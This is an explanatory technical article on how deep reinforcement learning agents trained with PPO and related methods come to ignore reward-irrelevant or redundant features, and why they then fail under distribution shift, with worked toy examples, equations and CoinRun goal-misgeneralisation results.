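# Deep reinforcement learning agents that ignore features irrelevant to reward, and how they fail when the environment changes

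## Reward, features and the ways an environment can change

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The learning program, or *agent*, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Its designers don't specify which properties of the environment it should detect. The network learns to respond to properties that affect reward, and a property that had no effect on reward during training may end up with no influence on what the agent does. Designers often want this, since most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. It becomes a problem when the environment changes and the ignored property starts to matter.

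In an invented example, a simulated robot carries parcels across a warehouse to a loading bay. It earns 1 point per delivery and loses 0.01 points per step. Some floor tiles are yellow and others are grey, but the colour has no effect in the simulator. After a few million training steps, the robot delivers every parcel by the shortest route, whatever the colour of the tiles. The warehouse then starts using yellow for tiles with a slippery coating. The colour is still visible in the camera image, but the robot still takes the shortest route and slides into the shelves. More training in the old warehouse would not have helped, because yellow and grey tiles were equivalent there.

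### Returns, policies and representations

The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: here, the positions of robot, parcel, shelves and tiles. An *observation* is what reaches the agent, such as a camera image, and it can leave part of the state out. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward* $r_t$. Its aim is to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write in the standard way:

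$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 50 steps from now adds about 0.61 to the present return. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it adds about 0.005, so a feature that affects reward only that far ahead has almost no effect on training.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent has only observations, the policy depends on the current observation, or on the whole history of observations if the network has a memory. The *value function* $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

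The *representation* is the vector $x_t = \phi(o_t)$ that the network computes from the observation $o_t$ and uses to choose actions or predict value. Echchahed and Castro use a self-driving car to illustrate what a good representation leaves out. The car can detect the colour of buildings and the species of roadside trees, but it does not need them to navigate. They argue that too much information in the vector slows learning, while too little keeps the agent from ever reaching the best policy. How much is right depends on the set of tasks, though. A representation without floor colour is ideal for the first warehouse but useless for avoiding the tiles in the second.

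*Actor-critic* methods train two parts together: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used in many of the experiments on this subject, is an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy. The critic's purpose is to help the actor learn. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) describes its role in PPO as reducing the variance of the estimates used to update the policy.

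The actor and critic need not depend on the same features. Suppose some parcels are worth 2 points and others 1. The critic has to tell them apart to predict the return, but the actor does not, since the best route is the same for both. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when the actor and critic have separate networks, their representations specialise in different kinds of information. Many agents instead use one encoder for both, so the two objectives compete to shape a single vector.

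### Levels, and what a test on new ones measures

An agent trained in only one building could memorise it. Researchers therefore train agents on a collection of *levels*, each an instance of the environment with its own layout and appearance. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalises this setup as a *contextual Markov decision process*. A context $c$, fixed during an episode, determines the starting states, dynamics, observations and rewards, and a distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each context. In the warehouse, $c$ might set the arrangement of shelves, the wall colour and the position of the bay.

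In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games from OpenAI, the context is just a random seed. The standard protocol is to train for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and then to measure performance on the full distribution of levels. Testing is *zero-shot*, which means that the agent gets no further training on the levels it meets there. The *generalisation gap* is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out ones, that is, levels kept out of training:

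$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{held-out levels})$$

A small gap between training and test performance does not show that a policy performs well. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy will probably have a gap of zero, and they recommend performance on the test levels as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

A second limit, more important here, is that held-out levels may come from the same generator as the training levels. If the warehouse generator always makes paint harmless, the robot can face ten thousand new warehouses without losing any return, and the test still won't show how it copes with slippery yellow tiles.

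### Five classes of feature

A *feature* is a property of the situation that an agent could detect. To decide whether one is relevant, take two situations that are alike in everything else and compare them. If some action brings a different expected reward on the current step, the feature is relevant to immediate reward. If some action leads to a different expected return, it is relevant to return, however late the difference arrives. That gives five classes, each with a short name:

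1. *Immediate*: relevant to the reward of the current step. Example: whether the loaded robot is one tile from the bay. If it is, the next move earns a point.
2. *Delayed*: relevant only to later reward. A lamp flashes at the start of each trip to show which of two gates is open. The flash has no effect on that step's reward, but a robot that heads for the wrong gate loses thirty steps.
3. *Redundant*: relevant, but another cue supplies the same information throughout training. A green sign hangs over the bay, and in every training warehouse the bay is also at the east wall.
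4. *Newly relevant*: irrelevant in training, relevant after a change. This is the yellow floor.
5. *Always irrelevant*: irrelevant before and after. The colour of the walls, say.

Some research on representations uses a narrower idea of relevance, and the difference matters for delayed features. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) divides an agent's internal state into a task-relevant part and a distractor part, and requires that the distractor part carry no information about the reward at the same time step: $\mathrm{MI}(r_t; s_t^-) = 0$ for every $t$, where MI is mutual information. The lamp meets that condition because the reward on the step when it flashes is the same whichever gate is open. The condition alone would therefore allow a model to treat the lamp as a distractor. Something else, such as the need to predict later rewards, has to prevent this.

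The theory of learning from labelled examples has an older and more exact treatment of redundancy. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* sets out definitions from John and colleagues (1994). Roughly, a feature is *strongly* relevant if predictions get worse without it even when all the other features remain, and *weakly* relevant if it adds information only alongside some smaller subset of them. If an exact copy of a strongly relevant feature is added, both become only weakly relevant, because either can replace the other. A learner can discard some weakly relevant features but not all.

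The definitions don't determine which copy an agent should drop, and the choice makes no difference in training. A robot that steers by the green sign and a robot that always heads east earn the same return until someone builds a bay on the north side. "East" is then a *proxy cue*, one that goes with reward in training but need not do so afterwards. The best-known real case is the platform game CoinRun, where the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the training levels. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about test design, noting that if two factors always vary together during training, the policy cannot learn that they can vary separately.

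Which cue an agent relies on may depend on how easy each is to extract. Hermann (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on synthetic data with features of controlled difficulty, and found cases where an easy, weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder one that predicted better. Those networks were supervised, meaning they learned from correct answers, so the result only suggests that the same could happen in reinforcement learning.

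Nothing in the training data separates newly relevant features from always irrelevant ones. In the old warehouse, neither floor colour nor wall colour has ever changed a reward or the outcome of a move, so a method that learns from reward alone has no grounds for keeping one and dropping the other. Only someone who knows or guesses what will change can tell them apart. Saying that the agent should have attended to floor colour therefore criticises the training environments at least as much as the algorithm.

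The five classes do not depend on whether the agent can influence a feature. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) sorts features by whether the agent can control them and whether they are relevant to reward, and concentrates on relevant features that the agent cannot control. Its test case is a bit that by default flips at random, with a reward of 1 whenever the action matches it. Methods that keep only what the agent can control, or only what it can predict, will lose this bit, and the paper argues that only the reward separates it from random noise. The flash of the lamp in the warehouse is a feature of this type. For some features, then, reward is the only way to tell that they matter now, even though it is a poor guide to which features may matter later.

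### Not encoded, or encoded and not used

A feature may have no effect on what an agent does because the representation does not contain it, or because the later layers, which turn the representation into actions, do not use it. A feature is *encoded* if someone can read it off the representation, and *used* if changing it changes what the agent does. The sliding robot did not use floor colour, but we cannot tell from its driving whether it encoded floor colour.

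Language researchers found the same distinction between encoding and use when they worked with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties even when the models could not use them for their task. A successful probe is therefore evidence only that a network encodes a property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use directly by removing a property from the representation and measuring how much the main task suffers. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) extends the caution from what a network does now to how it will respond to more training.

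A network can also encode a feature to varying degrees. Hermann found that training only partly suppressed task-irrelevant features, and that a trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network trained on a different task. Much of what a representation encodes may be left over from before training.

*CausalDreamer* (2026) tests an agent built to sort its representation into reward-relevant and reward-irrelevant groups. The experiment rendered two simulated control tasks twice, from the same starting states and with the same actions, changing only the background. On one task, 79% of the resulting change in the representation fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, and on the other, 74% did. The rest, about a fifth to a quarter, reached the part that predicts reward, although the background was irrelevant to reward. In a comparison representation without the sorting,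 the change spread almost evenly. These figures measure how the agent encoded the change, not whether it acted differently.

Encoding colour would not have stopped the robot from sliding on the first day, because nothing in training could have taught it that yellow surfaces are slippery. Encoding colour may help afterwards, if the robot goes on learning, because the network can attach a new response to yellow without first having to learn to detect it.

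### What changes, and which features it brings into play

*Distribution shift* means a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by breaking a single step of interaction into its factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

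From left to right, the factors give the state (which the environment draws only at the start of an episode), the observation, the action, the next state $s'$ and the reward. A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. Timing is separate in this framework, because the same change can happen between training and deployment or during ongoing learning. The action factor covers changes in how the policy runs, such as storing its numbers at lower precision. These can alter behaviour but don't change any feature's relevance, so only the other four factors matter here.

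| What changes | In the warehouse | Features it can make important |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states, $p(s_0)$ | The bay is now on the north side | Redundant features, once the two cues disagree |
| Observations, $p(o \mid s)$ | Dust hides the green sign from the camera | Redundant features, once the cue in use disappears |
| Dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Yellow tiles become slippery | Newly relevant features, through later reward |
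| Reward, $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Parcels with a red label stop paying | Newly relevant features, including for immediate reward |

The split between the upper and lower rows follows from the definitions. If the agent can see the whole state, the best achievable $Q(s,a)$ depends only on the dynamics, the reward and the discount factor. A feature that makes no difference in any possible state can therefore become relevant only if the dynamics or the reward change.

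In practice, however, an irrelevant feature can become relevant without any change in the physics. Suppose yellow tiles had always been slippery but lay in a corner that the robot never had reason to cross. Floor colour would have been irrelevant everywhere the robot went, but a new starting position could make it matter.

Sorting real changes into these rows takes some care. Wibowo and colleagues count a new but static background colour as a change of starting state, because the environment sets it at reset. They count a moving background as a change in dynamics and a repositioned camera as a change in observation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) had earlier sorted changes by whether they affected a robot's starting state, sensors, actuators or dynamics, with examples such as a different camera, a worn motor or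 a heavier object. It had no category for a change in reward.

An agent may also be unable to tell that its environment has changed. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time with a normal camera, and later starts on the left 30% of the time with a mirrored one. It sees "left" on 70% of starts in both cases, so it can detect the mirroring only by moving. If a shop sign were also in view, its reversed lettering would be the only clue available before the agent moved, even though the direction of the lettering had never mattered before.

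Reward changes are even harder to detect. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary between levels, the policy often needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy can solve every level. If a robot keeps delivering red-label parcels after they stop earning reward, and nothing indicates the change, it has not necessarily ignored a relevant feature.

A fall in return after a shift does not by itself show that an agent ignored something it should have used. Wibowo and colleagues report figures from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy earned 5,751 with clean sensor readings and 901 when random noise (standard deviation 0.10) was added to the readings at test time. The noise made the readings less reliable without making any previously irrelevant feature relevant.

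The opposite mistake, relying on something that never mattered, can do just as much harm. In the same paper's summary of RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, the method VRL3 succeeded on about 90% of attempts at a set of robotic manipulation tasks in the original scene, but on none after the colours of the background and objects and the texture of the table changed. Another method, PIE-G, fell from about 86% to 65%. The starting figures are approximate because they were read off published learning curves. These colours are close to a pure case of features that are always irrelevant, and the agent whose behaviour depended on them less did better.

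Benchmarks mostly test the kinds of change in the upper rows of the table. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2023, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the observations, while 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute this largely to engineering, since redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Only one environment varied the dynamics alone, and none varied only the reward.

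## How PPO's training signal decides which features the policy uses

In PPO, reward changes the network only through an update that computes new weights from a batch of experience. Whether the warehouse robot comes to use floor colour therefore depends on what the update does with a feature that made no difference to any return. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same objective as the starting point for work on language models. The numerical settings below are for the easier difficulty of Procgen and come from the paper that introduced it, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019).

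### One update, step by step

The agent first plays 256 steps in each of 64 parallel copies of the game, making 16,384 decisions with its current policy. The program stores each observation, the action and its probability, the reward, and the critic's prediction. All of this data comes from the policy's own behaviour, so a feature that matters only in places the agent never visits cannot affect the update. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), this dependence can also make bad behaviour reinforce itself, because an oversized update makes the policy worse and the worse policy then collects the next batch.

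The program next estimates how much better each action was than the policy's average from that state. This quantity is the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The estimate starts from the critic's one-step prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.60 from the robot's present tile and 0.70 from the next one, and the step costs 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the error is about +0.09, which counts in favour of the step. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding the later errors with shrinking weights:

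$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the first error remains. PPO cuts the sum off at the end of the batch and uses the critic's prediction there to estimate the return from later steps.

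The optimiser then adjusts the actor to make actions with positive advantage more likely. PPO measures the change in an action's probability with the ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.50 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.60 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 if its advantage is negative. PPO needs this limit because it trains on each batch several times. On Procgen, it makes three passes over each batch in eight minibatches of 2,048 decisions, for a total of 24 gradient steps. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy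 gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

During the same passes the optimiser fits the critic by minimising a squared error, $L^{\text{VF}} = (V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$. The target is usually the old prediction plus the advantage estimate. The optimiser also adds an *entropy bonus* $S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and so keeps the agent exploring. The whole objective is

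$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L_t^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

with $c_2 = 0.01$ on Procgen. No term refers to any particular feature. Each shapes the representation only through the gradient that flows back from the network's outputs.

| Term | Features it can build into the representation |
|---|---|
| Clipped objective | Those that change which action is better |
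| Critic loss | Those that predict return, even if the best action stays the same |
| Entropy bonus | None by itself; it pulls the action probabilities together, which weakens the influence of every feature |

The value of a parcel therefore enters through the critic loss, and reaches the actor's representation only if the two parts share an encoder.

### Why an irrelevant feature gets no lasting push

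Take a single choice between left and right. Let $z$ be +1 on yellow tiles and −1 on grey ones, with both colours equally common and unrelated to anything else. The policy goes right with probability $p = \sigma(u + wz)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $u$ collects the influence of all other features, and $w$ is the weight on floor colour. Policy-gradient methods move $w$ along the average of $\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w} A(s,a)$, which for this policy works out as

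$$g_w = \mathbb{E}\left[z \cdot p(1-p) \cdot \left(A(s,\text{right}) - A(s,\text{left})\right)\right]$$

If $w = 0$, neither $p$ nor the advantages depend on colour, so the expectation splits into $\mathbb{E}[z]$ times the rest. Since $\mathbb{E}[z] = 0$, the gradient is zero, with the upward contribution to $w$ from yellow tiles cancelling the downward contribution from grey tiles. Clipping doesn't change this, because the old and new policies are identical at the start of each round, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient.

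The argument assumes that the feature $z$ averages zero. If $z$ were 1 on yellow tiles and 0 on grey, $w$ would get a gradient whenever moving right was better on average. But $w$ would then only be substituting for a constant preference for moving right, which other weights could supply equally well.

Networks start from random weights, so $w$ rarely starts at exactly zero. Suppose right is better by the same margin on both colours, and the policy goes right with probability 0.9 on yellow and 0.6 on grey. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 on yellow and 0.24 on grey, so the probability on grey catches up and $w$ shrinks. The entropy bonus also helps shrink $w$, because the best compromise between advantage and randomness is the same probability on both colours. Both effects take time, so a trained network may keep some of its accidental sensitivity to colour.

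In a finite batch, the gradient contributions from the two colours do not cancel exactly. If a batch held 2,048 independent decisions, the remainder in the average gradient would typically be about 1/45 of the standard deviation of single-decision gradients. Its sign changes from batch to batch, so $w$ wanders instead of growing steadily. Real decisions are less independent, because neighbouring frames come from the same episode.

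PPO probably makes the noise matter more in two ways. It passes over each batch several times, which pushes $w$ repeatedly in the same accidental direction. PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each minibatch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) lists this step among the differences between PPO and A2C. Late in training, when the real differences between actions are small, rescaling keeps the random errors large.

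Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which is different from strengthening whatever was active in the network when the reward arrived. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, originally claimed something like the latter about policy-gradient methods, but its author corrected this in November 2022. The network may well have responded to floor colour on every rewarded trip, but this did not strengthen the policy's use of colour, because colour was never associated with a difference in advantage between actions.

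### Two cues for one coin

Two redundant features pose a different problem, because both correlate with advantage and the gradient strengthens the policy's use of both. The standard example is CoinRun with every training coin at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which collecting the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else is rewarded.

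Two numbers are enough for a toy version. Let $x_1$ be +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Let $x_2$ be a cue from the layout of the level, always 3, so that its signal is three times as strong as the coin's. The policy moves right with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ and earns 1 for moving towards the coin. In training $x_1 = +1$ throughout, so the expected reward is $p = \sigma(w_1 + 3w_2)$ and the gradients are

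$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_1} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial w_2} = 3\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient ascent from zero therefore keeps $w_2 = 3w_1$ at every step. The input to the sigmoid in training is $w_1 + 3 \times 3w_1 = 10w_1$. The policy moves right 99% of the time when this input reaches $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$, at $w_1 = 0.46$ and $w_2 = 1.38$.

If the coin moves to the left, the input becomes $-0.46 + 3 \times 1.38 = 3.68$, and the policy still moves right, away from the coin, 97.5% of the time. The policy does use the coin by the definitions used so far, since moving it lowers the probability of going right by 1.5 percentage points, but the layout cue outweighs it. A stronger signal makes its weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight, so a cue three times as strong has nine times the influence.

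Which features the policy uses depends on their relative salience. The first column of results below comes from plain gradient ascent, and the second from Adam, the optimiser Cobbe and colleagues use. All policies move right 99% of the time in training.

| Strength of layout cue (coin = 1) | Moves right with coin on left: gradient ascent | The same with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% |
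| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 82% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 91% |

More training makes the failure worse. With the layout cue at 3 and plain gradient ascent, a policy that moves right 90% of the time in training still does so 85% of the time once the coin moves. If it moves right 99.9% of the time in training, it does so 99.6% of the time after the coin moves. The gradient also shrinks as the policy succeeds, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at the start to about 0.01 at 99%, leaving very little gradient to strengthen the coin's weight.

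Supervised learning researchers call a version of this effect *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the analysis to classifiers with several predictive features. Once a classifier gets an example right using one fast-learned feature, that example contributes little further gradient, and the other features stop developing. The paper proves, for a simplified network and two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. It adds that ignoring weak features can limit overfitting if the dominant feature still predicts the label at test time.

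Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step follows only the sign of the gradient. In the toy example, both weights grow at the same rate throughout training, because the second gradient is always three times the first and Adam divides each by a running estimate of its own size. This reduces the failure from 97.5% to 91%.

How much Adam helps in a real network is less clear. Vasudeva and colleagues found that, on a synthetic classification task, a model trained with gradient descent used one of two informative dimensions, while one trained with Adam used both. Adam also did better on six benchmark datasets with misleading cues. In the introductory example of *Gradient Starvation*, however, where two classes are only just separable along one axis, switching to Adam did not make the network use the other axis. These results come from supervised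 classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO.

A feature's salience depends on the network as well as the image. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on collages that pair a simple handwritten digit with a more complex photograph. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, but changing only its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, could make it rely more on either half.

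*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest test with PPO. The agents saw 8×8 mazes as images. They earned 1 point for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Colour and shape were redundant cues for the goal. All agents trained on one goal object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for another 3 million. After training, Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

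The choices were consistent enough that one score per object, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and the cross was the most salient feature and black the least. When agents learned a second goal that shared a feature with the first, the shared feature grew stronger, and the new feature ended up much weaker than it would have been without the shared one.

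The toy example reproduces this last effect. Suppose earlier training has left $w_2$ at 1.2 and $w_1$ at 0. The policy already moves right 97% of the time, so it has little left to learn. By the time it reaches 99%, $w_1$ has grown only to 0.10, compared with 0.46 for a policy that started from zero. When the coin is on the left, the policy with earlier training still moves right 98.8% of the time.

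Brown and Young used a similar calculation as a predictive model. They represented an agent by a few variables, simulated gradient ascent on those variables for each training history, and compared the predicted choices with the real ones. The simulated objective was only the probability of reaching the goal plus an entropy term. The predictions matched the real choices well, including for kinds of training history not used for fitting. The mazes were small and had only a handful of features, and Brown and Young chose the setting so that the relevant features would be easy to name.

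Training levels with the coin on the left would break the tie, since each one pushes $w_1$ up and $w_2$ down. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the failure became less common in CoinRun itself as more training levels had randomly placed coins.

### Features that matter only later

Delayed features are hard to learn because many steps separate a decision from the reward that depends on it. On Procgen, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. A reward 100 steps away keeps $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$ of its value in the return, but a prediction error 100 steps away enters the advantage with weight $(0.999 \times 0.95)^{100} \approx 0.005$. Schulman and colleagues (2015) described the estimator's horizon as roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is about 20 here, compared with about 1,000 for the discount factor alone.

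When a feature affects reward only many steps later, PPO has to rely on the critic to link the two. Suppose a lamp shows a warehouse robot which gate is open, the gates are 100 steps from the lamp, and the robot loses one point if it goes to the wrong gate. The lamp stays lit the whole time. If the critic does not encode the lamp, its prediction stays the same when the robot turns the wrong way. The prediction error of −1 comes only at the closed gate, and it lowers the estimated advantage of the turn by 0.005. If the random error in a single advantage estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 10,000 independent turns for the standard error of the average to shrink to 0.005.

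If the critic does encode the lamp, its prediction drops by up to 0.9 at the turn, and the advantage reflects the mistake immediately. Schulman and colleagues showed that, in general, with an exact value function, an action's whole effect on later rewards appears in the first prediction error, and the later errors average zero.

The critic needs time to reach that point. When its targets come from the advantage estimate, an error at the gate changes the target 20 steps earlier by 35% of the error, and the target 100 steps earlier by 0.5%. After the critic has fitted those targets, the next batch produces errors at somewhat earlier steps, so the critic takes many updates to learn the prediction for early states. In their 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues instead used the full discounted return as the target, which gives the early states 90% of the signal at once. They noticed no difference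 in performance between the two choices.

The lamp is also hard to learn from because a robot that picks gates at random gets the same average return whichever gate is open. The lamp therefore predicts return only in combination with the robot's position, and the critic has to learn that combination. If the lamp flashes once and goes dark, as in the original example, the network also needs memory. The default Procgen agents have no memory and see one frame at a time.

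### A2C, IMPALA and DQN

*Advantage actor-critic* (A2C), an older method, updates the policy once per batch with no clipping. Huang and colleagues proved that PPO with a single pass over the unsplit batch has the same gradient as A2C on the same data. When they also matched the remaining settings, the two programs produced identical networks after 3,000 steps on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The points above about irrelevant and redundant features therefore also apply to A2C.

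A2C has an even shorter credit horizon than PPO. It normally collects 5 steps at a time with $\lambda = 1$, so rewards more than a few steps away can affect the advantage only through the critic's prediction. In PPO, the later error still has at least a small effect on the advantage.

IMPALA is a distributed actor-critic method from DeepMind in which many copies of the agent collect experience while a central learner updates the network. The copies run slightly outdated policies, so the learner reweights their data by a capped ratio of new to old action probabilities. The policy term is still an advantage times the gradient of a log-probability, so on average it neither increases nor decreases the policy's use of an irrelevant feature. The name IMPALA can also refer to the method's convolutional network, which Cobbe and colleagues train with PPO.

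Deep Q-learning (DQN) has no separate actor. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and then picks the action with the highest value. To fit the target accurately, the network needs any feature that changes return, including the value of a parcel. It learns about features that affect only later rewards entirely through predictions passed back from each state to the one before it, one step at a time in the basic version.

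DQN fails completely in the toy example. Let $Q(\text{right}) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a target of 1 in training, and let $Q(\text{left})$ stay at 0. Gradient descent from zero again keeps $w_2 = 3w_1$ and stops at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. When the coin is on the left, $Q(\text{right})$ is still 0.8, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value goes right every time.

### Is PPO especially prone?

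The two-cue result isn't specific to PPO. Every training observation in the example is the pair $(1, 3)$, so any loss that depends on the weights only through $w_1 + 3w_2$ has a gradient in that direction. Clipping or extra passes can change the step length, but under plain gradient ascent they cannot change the ratio of the weights.

The same failure can occur without any reward. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) analyses robot policies trained on datasets and finds that the failure requires two conditions. The misleading cue must appear alongside the correct one in the data, and it must be easier for the model to use. PPO training on CoinRun meets both conditions, as would any other method that learned from the same levels. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a simple example of the first condition, in which the goal is the only red object,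 so selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Some peculiarities of PPO could add to the problem. Repeated passes over the data and rescaled advantages may plausibly contribute through noise, but noise gives a feature accidental influence on the policy and doesn't make the agent ignore one. With $\lambda = 0.95$, learning to use features that affect reward only after a delay depends heavily on the critic, though less than in A2C. Loss of feature rank, a decline in the number of independent directions in the representation, may also matter, mainly when the agent has to relearn after the environment changes.

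The critic can also mislead the actor. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ is harmless on average, because it is the same whichever action the policy takes. But an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ enters the advantage with weight $\gamma(1-\lambda)$, about 0.05 on Procgen. If the critic overvalued yellow tiles by one point, the advantage of stepping onto one would be about 0.05 too high until training corrected the error. Any actor-critic method that uses its critic's predictions for later states can have this kind of error. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* reports more broadly that, in PPO and related methods, a separate critic tends to bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's own predictions easier to learn.

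Experiments have not settled whether PPO favours different features than other methods do. Brown and Young trained every agent with PPO, so their results cannot show whether another method would have weighted colour and shape differently, although their model predicted the agents' choices without including clipping or advantage estimation. Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with Rainbow, an improved DQN, and found PPO more consistent across the 16 games, with Rainbow well ahead in several. They trained and tested both methods on the full distribution of levels, so the comparison measures how fast each one learns, not how it behaves after a shift.

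## Which situations a reward-trained agent treats as the same

PPO does not consistently push an agent to use a feature that never affected which action was better. The network can therefore compute the same vector for two situations that differ only in that feature, such as a robot beside a yellow tile and the same robot beside a grey one. The layers that choose the action then treat both situations the same. Researchers call a mapping that merges states like this a *state abstraction*. Which states it merges limits which changes in the environment the agent can handle.

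If $\phi(s) = \phi(\tilde{s})$, a policy that depends only on $\phi$ must choose each action with the same probability in both states. When the representation stays fixed and only the later layers keep learning, they can reach the best possible behaviour in a new environment only if each group of merged states has at least one action that is optimal for all its members. Merging yellow tiles with grey ones meets this condition when the bay moves, because the best route still doesn't depend on colour. It fails the condition when yellow tiles become slippery, because the robot should then go round a yellow tile but straight over a grey one.

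A trained network rarely represents two states identically. It is more likely to give them similar vectors, and training does not require even that. Hermann's networks kept traces of features that were irrelevant to their task. The definitions below therefore describe what an agent can ignore without reducing its return in training, which may be more than it actually ignores.

### What a representation can preserve

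| The representation preserves | All states in a merged group must share |
|---|---|
| The best action (*reward-maximising*) | At least one optimal action |
| The value (*value-predictive*) | The expected return of each action, under one particular policy |
| The reward sequence (*reward-predictive*) | The expected reward at every later step, for every possible sequence of actions |

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, drew the contrast between reward-maximising and reward-predictive representations. The reward-predictive condition is the most demanding. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

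$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_t] = g_t(\phi(s), a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

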